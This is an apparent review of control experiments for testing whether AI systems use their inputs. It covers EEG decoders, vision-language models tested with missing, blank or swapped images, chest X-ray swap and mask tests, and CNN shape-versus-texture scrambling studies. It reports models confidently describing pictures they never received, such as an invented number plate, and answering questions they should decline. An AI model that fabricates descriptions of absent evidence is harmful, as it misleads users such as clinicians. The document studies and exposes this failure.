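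BLEU-1 would have been even more misleading. When Wang and colleagues compared each output with only the original sentence, the network that always wrote the same sentence scored highest, at 11.90, followed by SEMKEY at 8.98 and GLIM at 7.84.

A matching test provides stronger evidence for SEMKEY. Wang and colleagues compared the meaning of each output with 24 candidate sentences, one of which was correct. The correct sentence was the closest match 16.24% of the time for SEMKEY and 10.74% for GLIM, compared with 4.17% by chance. A decoder that recognised only whether the text was a film review or a Wikipedia article could narrow down the candidates and be right about 8.3% of the time. SEMKEY was right about twice as often, though estimates of the sentence's length and tone would also help.

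Some of this success may not come from the brain signal. SEMKEY's encoder also receives labels such as who the reader was and which ZuCo collection the recording came from. The second collection contains only Wikipedia sentences, so the collection label alone can reveal the topic. Wang and colleagues compare SEMKEY's topic accuracy of 83.51% with a chance level of 50%, but about three-quarters of the ZuCo recordings that Jo and colleagues list are of Wikipedia text. With a similar mix, a program that always answered "Wikipedia" would be right about 75% of the time.

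Training a network on noise, but with the true reader and collection labels, would show how well SEMKEY's design can do without any EEG. SEMKEY trained on EEG could also be tested by replacing each recording with one of the same reader reading a different sentence from the same collection. The input would still be ordinary EEG and the labels would still be correct, so a fall in the matching score would be much harder to attribute to unfamiliar input.

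## Replacing the picture in models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. If a model scores nearly as well without the pictures as with them, the test is a poor measure of vision, because many of the answers can be worked out from the questions alone. The model may still use the pictures when it has them, just as a radiologist who could guess many answers without the X-rays would still look at them if they were available. Different experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a test requires pictures and whether a model uses them.

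### Questions that give away their answers

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The wording implies that there is a fracture, and a fracture in a chest X-ray is probably in a rib. Other questions contain clues in the patient's history or in the answer options. The questions may also have been in a model's training data. When the prompt named the benchmark (standard test) that the questions came from, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without pictures rose, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark.

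Ordinary training does little to discourage guessing from the question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that reads the picture with the best possible model that ignores it. Their average training penalties differ by the amount of information the picture adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. Suppose the answer to a type of question is Yes 90% of the time, and the picture always shows which answer is correct. Reading the picture then lowers the penalty by an average of 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if Yes and No were equally common. If the question alone determines the answer, reading the picture does not lower the penalty at all.

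Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten collections, with and without the pictures. Having the picture raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the collection.

### Missing, blank and wrong pictures

Training data rarely include missing or mismatched pictures, so training doesn't determine how a model will respond to them. It may decline to answer, describe whatever it received, or answer as if it had the right picture. Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases where a model expresses no doubt while describing a picture it never received. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, answered that the plate was a Texas one, BYR 3342, when asked for the number plate in a nonexistent photograph.

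Ahmed and colleagues extended the term to black pictures and wrong ones. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, extra training on different mixtures of pictures, with declining as the correct response to any unsuitable picture. The table shows how often each version answered as if the picture supported the question:

| Pictures in the extra training | Black picture | Wrong picture, same field | Wrong picture, other field |
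|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Right and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

The version trained on right and black pictures declined every time it received a black one, yet it accepted more than nine in ten wrong pictures. An experimenter who tested it only with black pictures would think it could tell when the evidence was missing. The training on all four kinds worked better, but that version also declined 22.2% of the right pictures, up from 1.6% without extra training. (Another language model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted mirages.)

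Newer models also answer questions about unsuitable pictures. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on right pictures, black pictures and the same two kinds of wrong picture. The models answered when they should have declined on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right picture, so the highest possible share was 75%, and even the model with the lowest share answered about 76% of the questions that it should have declined.

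The models may still have processed the pictures. When Miah and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to first classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank, it was right 88.7% of the time. Evidently, a model that can recognise a wrong picture may still answer the question if nobody asks whether the picture fits.

Noise and a missing picture can also have opposite effects. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "unknown" as an answer option for yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B never answered "unknown" when there was no picture, but did so for 81% of pictures that were three-quarters noise. It answered "unknown" only 5% of the time when three-quarters of the picture was blacked out. LLaVA-7B never answered "unknown".

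### Nine versions of each chest X-ray

The most thorough comparison of these controls comes from chest radiology. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, and 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. The researchers kept each question the same and changed only the image. Across the experiments, they used nine versions:

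1. The original X-ray.
2. A same-label swap: another patient's X-ray with the same correct answer, so that a patient with pneumonia replaces a patient with pneumonia.
3. An opposite-label swap: another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer.
4. A target mask: a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding.
5. A corner mask: a rectangle of the same size in a distant corner.
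6. A matched mask: a rectangle of the same size in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror-image position.
7. No image.
8. Noise: one fixed image of random grey pixels with the mean and standard deviation of the X-rays.
9. A photograph of a cat.

The masks apply only to the 452 questions with a marked region, and the opposite-label swap applies only to the questions about findings, because a report sentence has no opposite label.

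Five of the eight systems are vision-language models. Two others, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the questions. The last, RAD-DINO, received only the X-rays and had a separate classifier for each finding.

### Answers that follow the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues start with the questions that a system answers correctly with the original X-ray, then calculate two percentages:

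- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.

A high OFR isn't enough to show that a system reads X-rays, because its answers might change whenever the patient does. The researchers therefore subtract the percentage of answers that change when the correct answer stays the same, which is 100 − UAR. They call the result the swap specificity premium:

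premium = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Qwen3-VL-32B had an OFR of 48.4. Its UAR was 74.3, so it changed 25.7% of its correct answers when only the patient changed. Its premium is therefore 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points.

A system that always answers Yes has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0 because its answers never change. Its premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0, however many questions have Yes as the correct answer. A system that tosses a coin for each answer has an OFR of 50 and a UAR of 50 in the long run, so its premium is also 0. A perfect system would have a premium of 100.

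| System | UAR | OFR | Premium | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (X-ray only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |
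| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | ignores image |

(Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula because it declined some questions, and the premium covers only those it answered in all three versions.)

The four systems in the first group have premiums clearly above zero. Mistral's premium could be zero within the margin of error, but its answers change with the image. It changed 13.6% of its correct answers when the label stayed the same and 15.0% when the label changed, so something in the X-rays affected its answers, but apparently not the finding. LLaVA-Med answered Yes to every question, even though it received every X-ray. The two question-only systems are in the third group by design. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

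A low premium can also mean that a system examines the X-ray but misreads it. Each question has two replacement X-rays, one with each label. If the answer changes after an opposite-label swap, the new answer is correct for the new X-ray. The premium is therefore the sum of the accuracies on the two sets of replacements, minus 100. Two radiologists in the study scored 86% and 82% on a set in which half the patients had the finding. If they read the replacements as accurately as that set, their premiums would be about 72 and 64.

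The swaps also don't show which information in the X-ray a system uses. The replacement X-rays match only on the finding in question, so a system could base its answer on a tube or another disease that often accompanies that finding. The direction from which the X-ray was taken may also affect the answer, since portable machines, used mostly for sicker patients, take it from the front. When the researchers kept only the questions for which both replacements had the same view as the original, the premiums of the four systems that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5. These are lower than the premiums for the full set of questions, although the remaining questions may differ in other ways.

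Accuracy alone would not have shown which systems use the X-rays. The question-only MedGemma scored 55.3% on all the questions, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions from a collection in which every patient has the finding, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points on the questions that both answered. Gemma does use X-rays, but these questions don't require one, since always answering Yes would score 100%. On the 1,976 questions that do require an X-ray, Gemma did better. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on Yes questions and on No questions, was 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the question-only MedGemma.

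### Saying No to noise

When the noise image replaced the X-rays, the three vision-language models that use images either answered No to each question about a finding or gave no answer. They still kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers with the noise image or the cat photograph, because No was the correct answer to some of the questions.

The share of answers that stay correct when noise replaces the image thus depends on the mix of questions. Of the 1,852 questions about findings, 750 have No as the correct answer, so a model that answers No to all of them scores 40.5%. The same model would score zero if every patient had the finding in question and 100% if none did, though its use of real X-rays would be the same in all three cases.

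LLaVA-Med kept all its correct answers when noise replaced the X-rays because it still answered Yes. Mistral kept 87.1%, mainly because it answered No to nearly every question even with the original X-rays. The noise test gives roughly the right impression in these two cases, since neither system's answers depend on whether the finding is present.

The noise control gives the wrong impression of RAD-DINO, which receives only the image and had the highest premium. RAD-DINO answered Yes to 76.6% of the noise displays and kept 65.1% of its correct answers, far more than the three vision-language models that use images. Ranking the systems by how much they lost on noise would therefore suggest that RAD-DINO relies on images less than Gemma does. RAD-DINO's classifiers must return an answer for any image, and for this noise image most of them happened to return Yes, which was the correct answer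 to most of the questions.

With the image removed, Qwen kept 64.3% of its correct answers and said Yes to 30.5% of the questions, although it had never said Yes to noise. MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4%. Gemma declined to answer every question about a finding when there was no image, 86% of them when it received the cat picture, and 45% when it received noise. Most of its replies to the cat picture were "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest", apparently cut off by the limit on answer length.

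Noise and missing images can show what a system does when it has no X-ray to read. Swaps can't show this because they always supply a genuine X-ray, so a good system has no reason to decline. This matters in a hospital, where an upload may fail and a system that declines is much safer than one that reports "no pneumonia". Noise also doesn't require labels or another patient's X-ray.

If a model answers No when noise replaces the X-ray, it may have looked for signs of pneumonia and found none, or it may have detected that the image wasn't an X-ray and given a default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that their noise and photograph tests can't separate these possibilities. Replacing the X-ray with one that has the opposite label can show whether the answer changes with the finding. A model that reads the X-ray often changes its answer after this swap, while one that gives the same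 default answer for every X-ray never does.

### Black rectangles and radiologists

The masks test whether a system uses the part of the X-ray that shows the finding. Covering the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, and covering a matched region elsewhere changed 9.6%, so much of the effect was specific to the marked region. The figures for Qwen were 17.5% and 13.5%. Most of Qwen's changes could therefore be reactions to the black rectangle itself, or to the loss of evidence on the other side of the chest, since some diseases affect both lungs. Qwen changed 9.8% of its answers when the rectangle was in a distant corner.

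RAD-DINO changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the marked region was blacked out, so a small change doesn't imply that a system ignores the image. The two radiologists who read 100 masked X-rays with findings also differed widely. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct on the originals, and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use images were in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. Many of the rectangles may have covered the wrong area. Two radiologists checked 120 of the marked regions, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, the other only 47.

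A model's confidence can't replace these tests. Qwen's confidence still averaged 82.3% in the correct answers that changed under the target mask, compared with 93.5% in those that didn't. One likely reason for the difference is that losing a little evidence can change an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one.

On the balanced set of 200 X-rays, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The main weakness of the four systems that use images was false alarms. They answered Yes for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. The radiologists had the advantage of sharper images, 512 pixels wide compared with 224 for the systems.

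Three radiologists also read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% on this set by answering Yes every time, and the question-only MedGemma scored 83.8%. Researchers who used only such X-rays could have concluded that AI outperforms radiologists, even though the system they tested ignored the image.

### High scores without any pictures

Asadi and colleagues looked for the same weakness in six widely used benchmarks. They gave four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) the questions without the pictures or videos, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, though this figure includes lucky guesses.

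On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without pictures. That is 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with pictures and 25% for random guessing, so part of the benchmark can be answered without pictures. The 28-point gain also shows that GPT-5.1 used the pictures for some questions, because a model that ignored them would have scored about the same both times. For the 829 questions it answered correctly without pictures, the scores don't show whether it used the pictures when it had them.

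Asadi and colleagues also report that for every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was greater than the accuracy the pictures added. Some of their own counts contradict this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without pictures and scored 68.8% with them, so the pictures added about 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they show that at least one leading model depended on the pictures for more than half its score.

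To find out how well a model could guess the answers, the researchers trained a small text-only language model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

This retrained control shows that the questions and options in ReXVQA contain enough clues for a high score, but it is not evidence that the other models or the radiologists ignored the X-rays. The comparison is also uneven, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of this kind, while radiologists have no reason to learn which of four options the benchmark's creators tend to make correct.

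### Leaving out the picture without saying so

To find out whether questions can be answered without their pictures, experimenters often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. In the guessing condition, the instructions also said "the image has been removed for this question. Take your best guess".

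The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess than under silent omission. On MMMU-Pro, silent omission gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and equal in two. The prior-only baseline therefore depends on the wording of the prompt. If a benchmark designer removes only the questions that a model can answer when told to guess, some that it can answer under silent omission will remain.

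Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. In their account, it reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, and otherwise behaves as if it had a picture, drawing on patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but the guessing prompt, unlike the ordinary one, also asked the model to write down its reason for the answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this request from the effect of telling the model that the picture is missing.

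Other details of the prompt also affect how often models describe a missing picture. When asked 200 questions about missing pictures with no further instructions, the leading models confidently described the pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, until the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt.

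### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to compare models on questions that need their pictures. They call it B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training questions, and remove whatever it can answer as well.
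4. Score all the models on the remaining questions, with pictures.

They applied this to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without the optional step. It removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 68.0% before the removal, compared with 67.1% and 68.2% after it.

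A model can answer a question correctly by luck, so removing the question doesn't show that its wording gives away the answer. If three models pick at random among four options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove 58% of the questions even if none contained a clue. With five models, the figure rises to 76%. Ahmed and colleagues checked this on the five models they had tested without pictures. At least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing by all five would have produced 69.9%. The models did worse than random guessing partly because they often gave no answer. GPT-5.5, for example, returned an empty response to 78.9% of the questions without pictures.

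The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret on their own. Every model guessed wrong on the remaining questions, so a model that ignored pictures and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A large fall after cleaning therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

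### The same answer with and without the picture

If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, it may have ignored the picture, or it may have used the picture and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a difference between the two cases. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded that it couldn't tell without the picture.

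They then reworded each question slightly in four ways. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like response and another a non-mirage-like response to the same picture. The researchers used these pairs to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether the response was mirage-like from the model's internal activity while it had the picture.

On VQA-RAD, a collection of short radiology questions, basic probes were right 75% of the time for the model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The probes' advantage was mostly smaller on two other benchmarks, and only about one percentage point for Ovis on one of them. Probes that compared the model's activity with and without the picture were right up to 98% of the time, but the label also comes from comparing those two conditions, which may make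 it easier to predict.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. With "textual biases", the model answers from the wording and uses no visual information. With "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they compare the model's probability for the correct answer, a*, after the full question Q with its probability after a bare "What is the answer?", written Q∅:

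PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the questions made the correct answer much more likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the questions made the correct answer less likely, yet the model still gave many mirage-like responses. The researchers hypothesize that these are the spurious images. Testing this would require changing the internal activity and checking whether the answers change. The labels would still be a problem, because if a model reads a normal X-ray correctly but would also guess "normal" without it, its answer counts as mirage-like.

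### Pictures that matter for the wrong reason

A benchmark can require pictures and still be a poor test of whether a model has seen the object it is asked about. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Removing the photographs lowered accuracy from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to chance. By this measure, POPE is much sounder than the benchmarks Asadi and colleagues tested. Yet with three-quarters of each photograph blacked out, the models still answered 76–81% of the questions correctly.

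The researchers then took photographs that did contain the object and blacked out only its pixels. Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes for 96% of the originals and 90% of the masked versions. This control leaves some of the information in place because the black shape keeps the object's outline, which can still identify, for example, a baseball glove. Covering a rectangle around the object, which hides the outline too, lowered the figure to 74%.

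In a stricter test, Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer was always No. Six models still answered Yes for 27% to 63% of the altered photographs, with Qwen3-VL-32B at 35%. These models perform close to chance without the picture, so they are using it, but they seem to use it partly to infer which objects that kind of scene usually contains.

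## Scrambling the arrangement of an image

Scrambling an image tests whether a network relies on the arrangement of the image's parts, whereas blacking out a part tests whether the network relies on that part. A network that recognises a zebra by its stripes should still recognise a scrambled zebra, while one that relies on the outline should fail.

### Tiles and seams

In patch scrambling, the size of the tiles determines how much of the image's layout is lost. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs 224 pixels wide into a 3 by 3 or a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. They treat the 3 by 3 shuffle as removing global shape and the 6 by 6 shuffle as removing local shape. A tile from the 3 by 3 grid is about 75 pixels wide and can hold a dog's whole head, while one from the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and might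 hold only an ear.

The cuts also break up textures. A pattern of fur 33 pixels across lies entirely inside one tile of the 3 by 3 grid in a little over 40% of its possible positions in the photograph, but inside one tile of the 6 by 6 grid in fewer than 3%. The finer shuffle therefore cuts through nearly every pattern of that size, whether it belongs to a shape or a texture.

Shuffling also adds straight edges to the picture, because the brightness jumps at the seams between tiles that were not neighbours before. Convolutional networks detect edges in their first layers, and ordinary photographs don't contain a grid of false ones, so the seams may cause part of a fall in the score. To estimate their effect, an experimenter could make each tile of an intact picture slightly lighter or darker at random, which creates seams but leaves everything in place.

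### Amplitude and phase

Phase scrambling of a whole picture creates no seams because it doesn't cut anything. The waves that it alters come from a calculation called the Fourier transform, and each is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes that covers the whole picture. In a picture N pixels wide and N pixels high, a wave's brightness at position (x, y) is

A cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ)

The numbers u and v are how many times the stripes repeat across and down the picture, so they set the stripes' width and direction. A is the amplitude, or the contrast between light and dark. φ is the phase, which determines where the light stripes fall. Changing the phase slides the stripes without altering their width, direction or contrast.

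An outline appears where the stripes of many waves line up. Phase scrambling keeps each wave's amplitude but randomizes its phase, so the stripes no longer line up anywhere. For example, a white dot on a black background consists of waves of equal amplitude whose light stripes all meet at the dot. With random phases, the same waves produce noise across the whole picture.

A phase-scrambled photograph looks like blurry clouds. It keeps the original's average brightness, overall contrast, and average similarity between pixels at any given distance and direction. A scrambled picket fence, for instance, still varies more from left to right than from top to bottom. These preserved properties make a phase-scrambled image much closer to a photograph than noise with independent pixels.

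Amplitudes alone can carry a lot of information about a picture's category, as Coggan and colleagues' brain scans suggested. A master's thesis by Erukude (2024), *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, gives some evidence that networks can use amplitudes. The convolutional network VGG16 reached 59% accuracy when trained on photographs from ten categories, and 38% when trained on Fourier transforms of the same photographs in greyscale. Guessing would give 10%. If the transforms showed only the amplitudes, as they usually do when people display them as pictures, the network reached 38% without phases. A low score on phase-scrambled photographs would then mean that a network hadn't learned to use the amplitudes, rather than that they were uninformative.

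### One scramble for every picture

When an experimenter retrains a network on scrambled pictures, a fixed scramble keeps all the information but breaks up the neighbourhoods that convolutional networks exploit. (For a test with fixed weights, using one scramble or many makes much less difference, because a network trained on intact pictures hasn't learned any scramble.)

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, measured the effect by applying one random rearrangement of pixels to all the training and test pictures. He trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit of the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures:

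| Pictures | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The scramble made almost no difference to the fully connected network. If a pixel moves from position 5 to position 900, the network can learn at position 900 the weight it would have learned at position 5. The convolutional network processes the image in windows of 3 by 3 pixels, and after the scramble the nine pixels in a window come from nine unrelated places. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by nearly 32 points, to slightly below that of the fully connected network. When Ivan replaced its layers with two whose filters took in pixels from a wider area, accuracy on the scrambled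 photographs rose to 62%.

The effect of a fixed scramble also depends on the task. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020), convolutional networks were better than fully connected ones at recognising objects in intact CIFAR10 pictures. A convolutional network with only about 6,000 weights roughly matched fully connected networks many times its size. As the scrambling increased, a large convolutional network lost its advantage over fully connected networks with the same number of weights. On texture-only pictures, scrambling hardly affected any of the networks. When the task was to estimate a picture's average colour, scrambling reduced the convolutional network's error, perhaps because it removed local patterns that had interfered with the estimate.

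### Scrambling to detect biased data

Retraining on scrambled pictures can also help reveal whether a data set has shortcuts. Erukude trained and tested VGG16 on six data sets after cutting the pictures into tiles and shuffling them. In a separate test, the network received only the 20-by-20-pixel square in the top left corner of each picture, which usually contained no part of the object.

| Data set | Intact | 32-pixel tiles | Single pixels | Corner only | Guessing |
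|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 59% | 30.3% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Natural images | 85% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| CT scans | 70% | 42% | 38% | 44% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 10% | 20% | 27.8% | 5% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 12.7% | 5% |

A score above chance on scrambled images can have a legitimate cause, although Erukude concludes from such scores that nearly all the data sets are biased. A 32-pixel tile may contain a wheel or an ear. Even scrambling single pixels preserves how much of each colour a picture contains, and colour is good evidence for some objects. This reasoning assumes a new scramble for each picture. With one fixed scramble, no information would be lost, and the score could not be used to judge bias. Erukude seems more likely to have used a new scramble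 for each picture, because VGG16 scored only 10% on Imagenette with single pixels, whereas Ivan's similar network reached 57% on ten categories with a fixed scramble.

The corners are better evidence. In COIL-20, the network identified about 39 of 140 objects from a corner of the background, when guessing would get 7. The photographer took these pictures in a controlled setting, and something about the lighting or the camera may have differed between objects. In ordinary photographs, a corner can also show sky or water, so success there may reflect an object's usual surroundings rather than a fault in the data collection.

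### Outlines and surfaces in conflict

The best-known dispute about layout is whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while the networks often identified them by texture.

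This is called a cue-conflict test. Its usual score, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two objects:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose one network gives the shape answer for 80 of 100 pictures and the texture answer for 20. Another gives the shape answer for 4, the texture answer for 1 and an unrelated answer for the rest. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the second hardly recognises anything. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

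Also in 2019, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, networks in which each unit receives information from a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet adds up evidence from these small squares and can't compare distant parts of a picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) gives BagNets' accuracies on ImageNet's 1,000 categories as 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3%, from the smallest squares to the largest. A network can therefore classify much of ImageNet without using the overall layout. As with any retrained control, this doesn't establish that ordinary networks do it that way.

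Burgert and colleagues have several objections to the cue-conflict test. The textures contain fragments of shape, such as parts of a chair. The texture also covers the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets more evidence for the texture. The people in the 2019 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background and left the object's outline unchanged, networks' shape bias rose, which supports the objection about backgrounds. People also have trouble with the textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a user study in which agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict pictures but only 0.29 for the textures. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

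### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead altered ordinary photographs to weaken one kind of information, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To weaken shape, they shuffled tiles in the two grids described above. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list of names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

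| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

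ViT and CLIP ViT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between every pair of patches. The other models are convolutional networks.

The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced every network's performance the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, so the gap between 27.6 and 61.8 must come from training. But modern training often includes altered pictures, such as pictures with squares cut out, and they acknowledge that these may resemble shuffled tiles. The newer version may simply have learned to tolerate the seams between tiles.

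In the same test, ResNet50 networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost more performance from smoothing and less from shuffling than those trained on everyday photographs. Many land-use categories, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures from above. What a network relies on therefore depends on its training data as well as its design.

These results conflict with those of 2019 less directly than the two titles suggest, because the experiments measure different things. A network might be able to recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur, but classify by the fur when the two disagree. A cue-conflict test would show a complete texture bias. Yet weakening either cue in an ordinary photograph would not reduce the network's accuracy, because the other would be enough to recognise the cat.

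The comparison between cues also depends on how much each alteration removes. The basic ResNet50 lost more from smoothing than from the 3 by 3 shuffle, so an experimenter who used only the coarse grid would have reached the opposite conclusion. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, but the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. These percentages are on different scales, but the 6 by 6 shuffle may well have been the more severe alteration.

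### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its score on standard measures of shape, though anyone can still recognise the object. Their alternative measures how well the pictures' categories remain separated:

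1. Convert each picture into a list of numbers that describe how strong its fine and coarse details are in different regions.
2. Using only the unaltered pictures, find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, for the unaltered pictures and for the altered ones.
4. Compute the Semantic Degradation Index, SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

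If J falls from 4 to 2, for example, the SDI is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues used many strengths of Gaussian blur to weaken texture, and many strengths of a grid distortion that bends the picture smoothly, without creating seams, to weaken shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more of their accuracy after blurring than after distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

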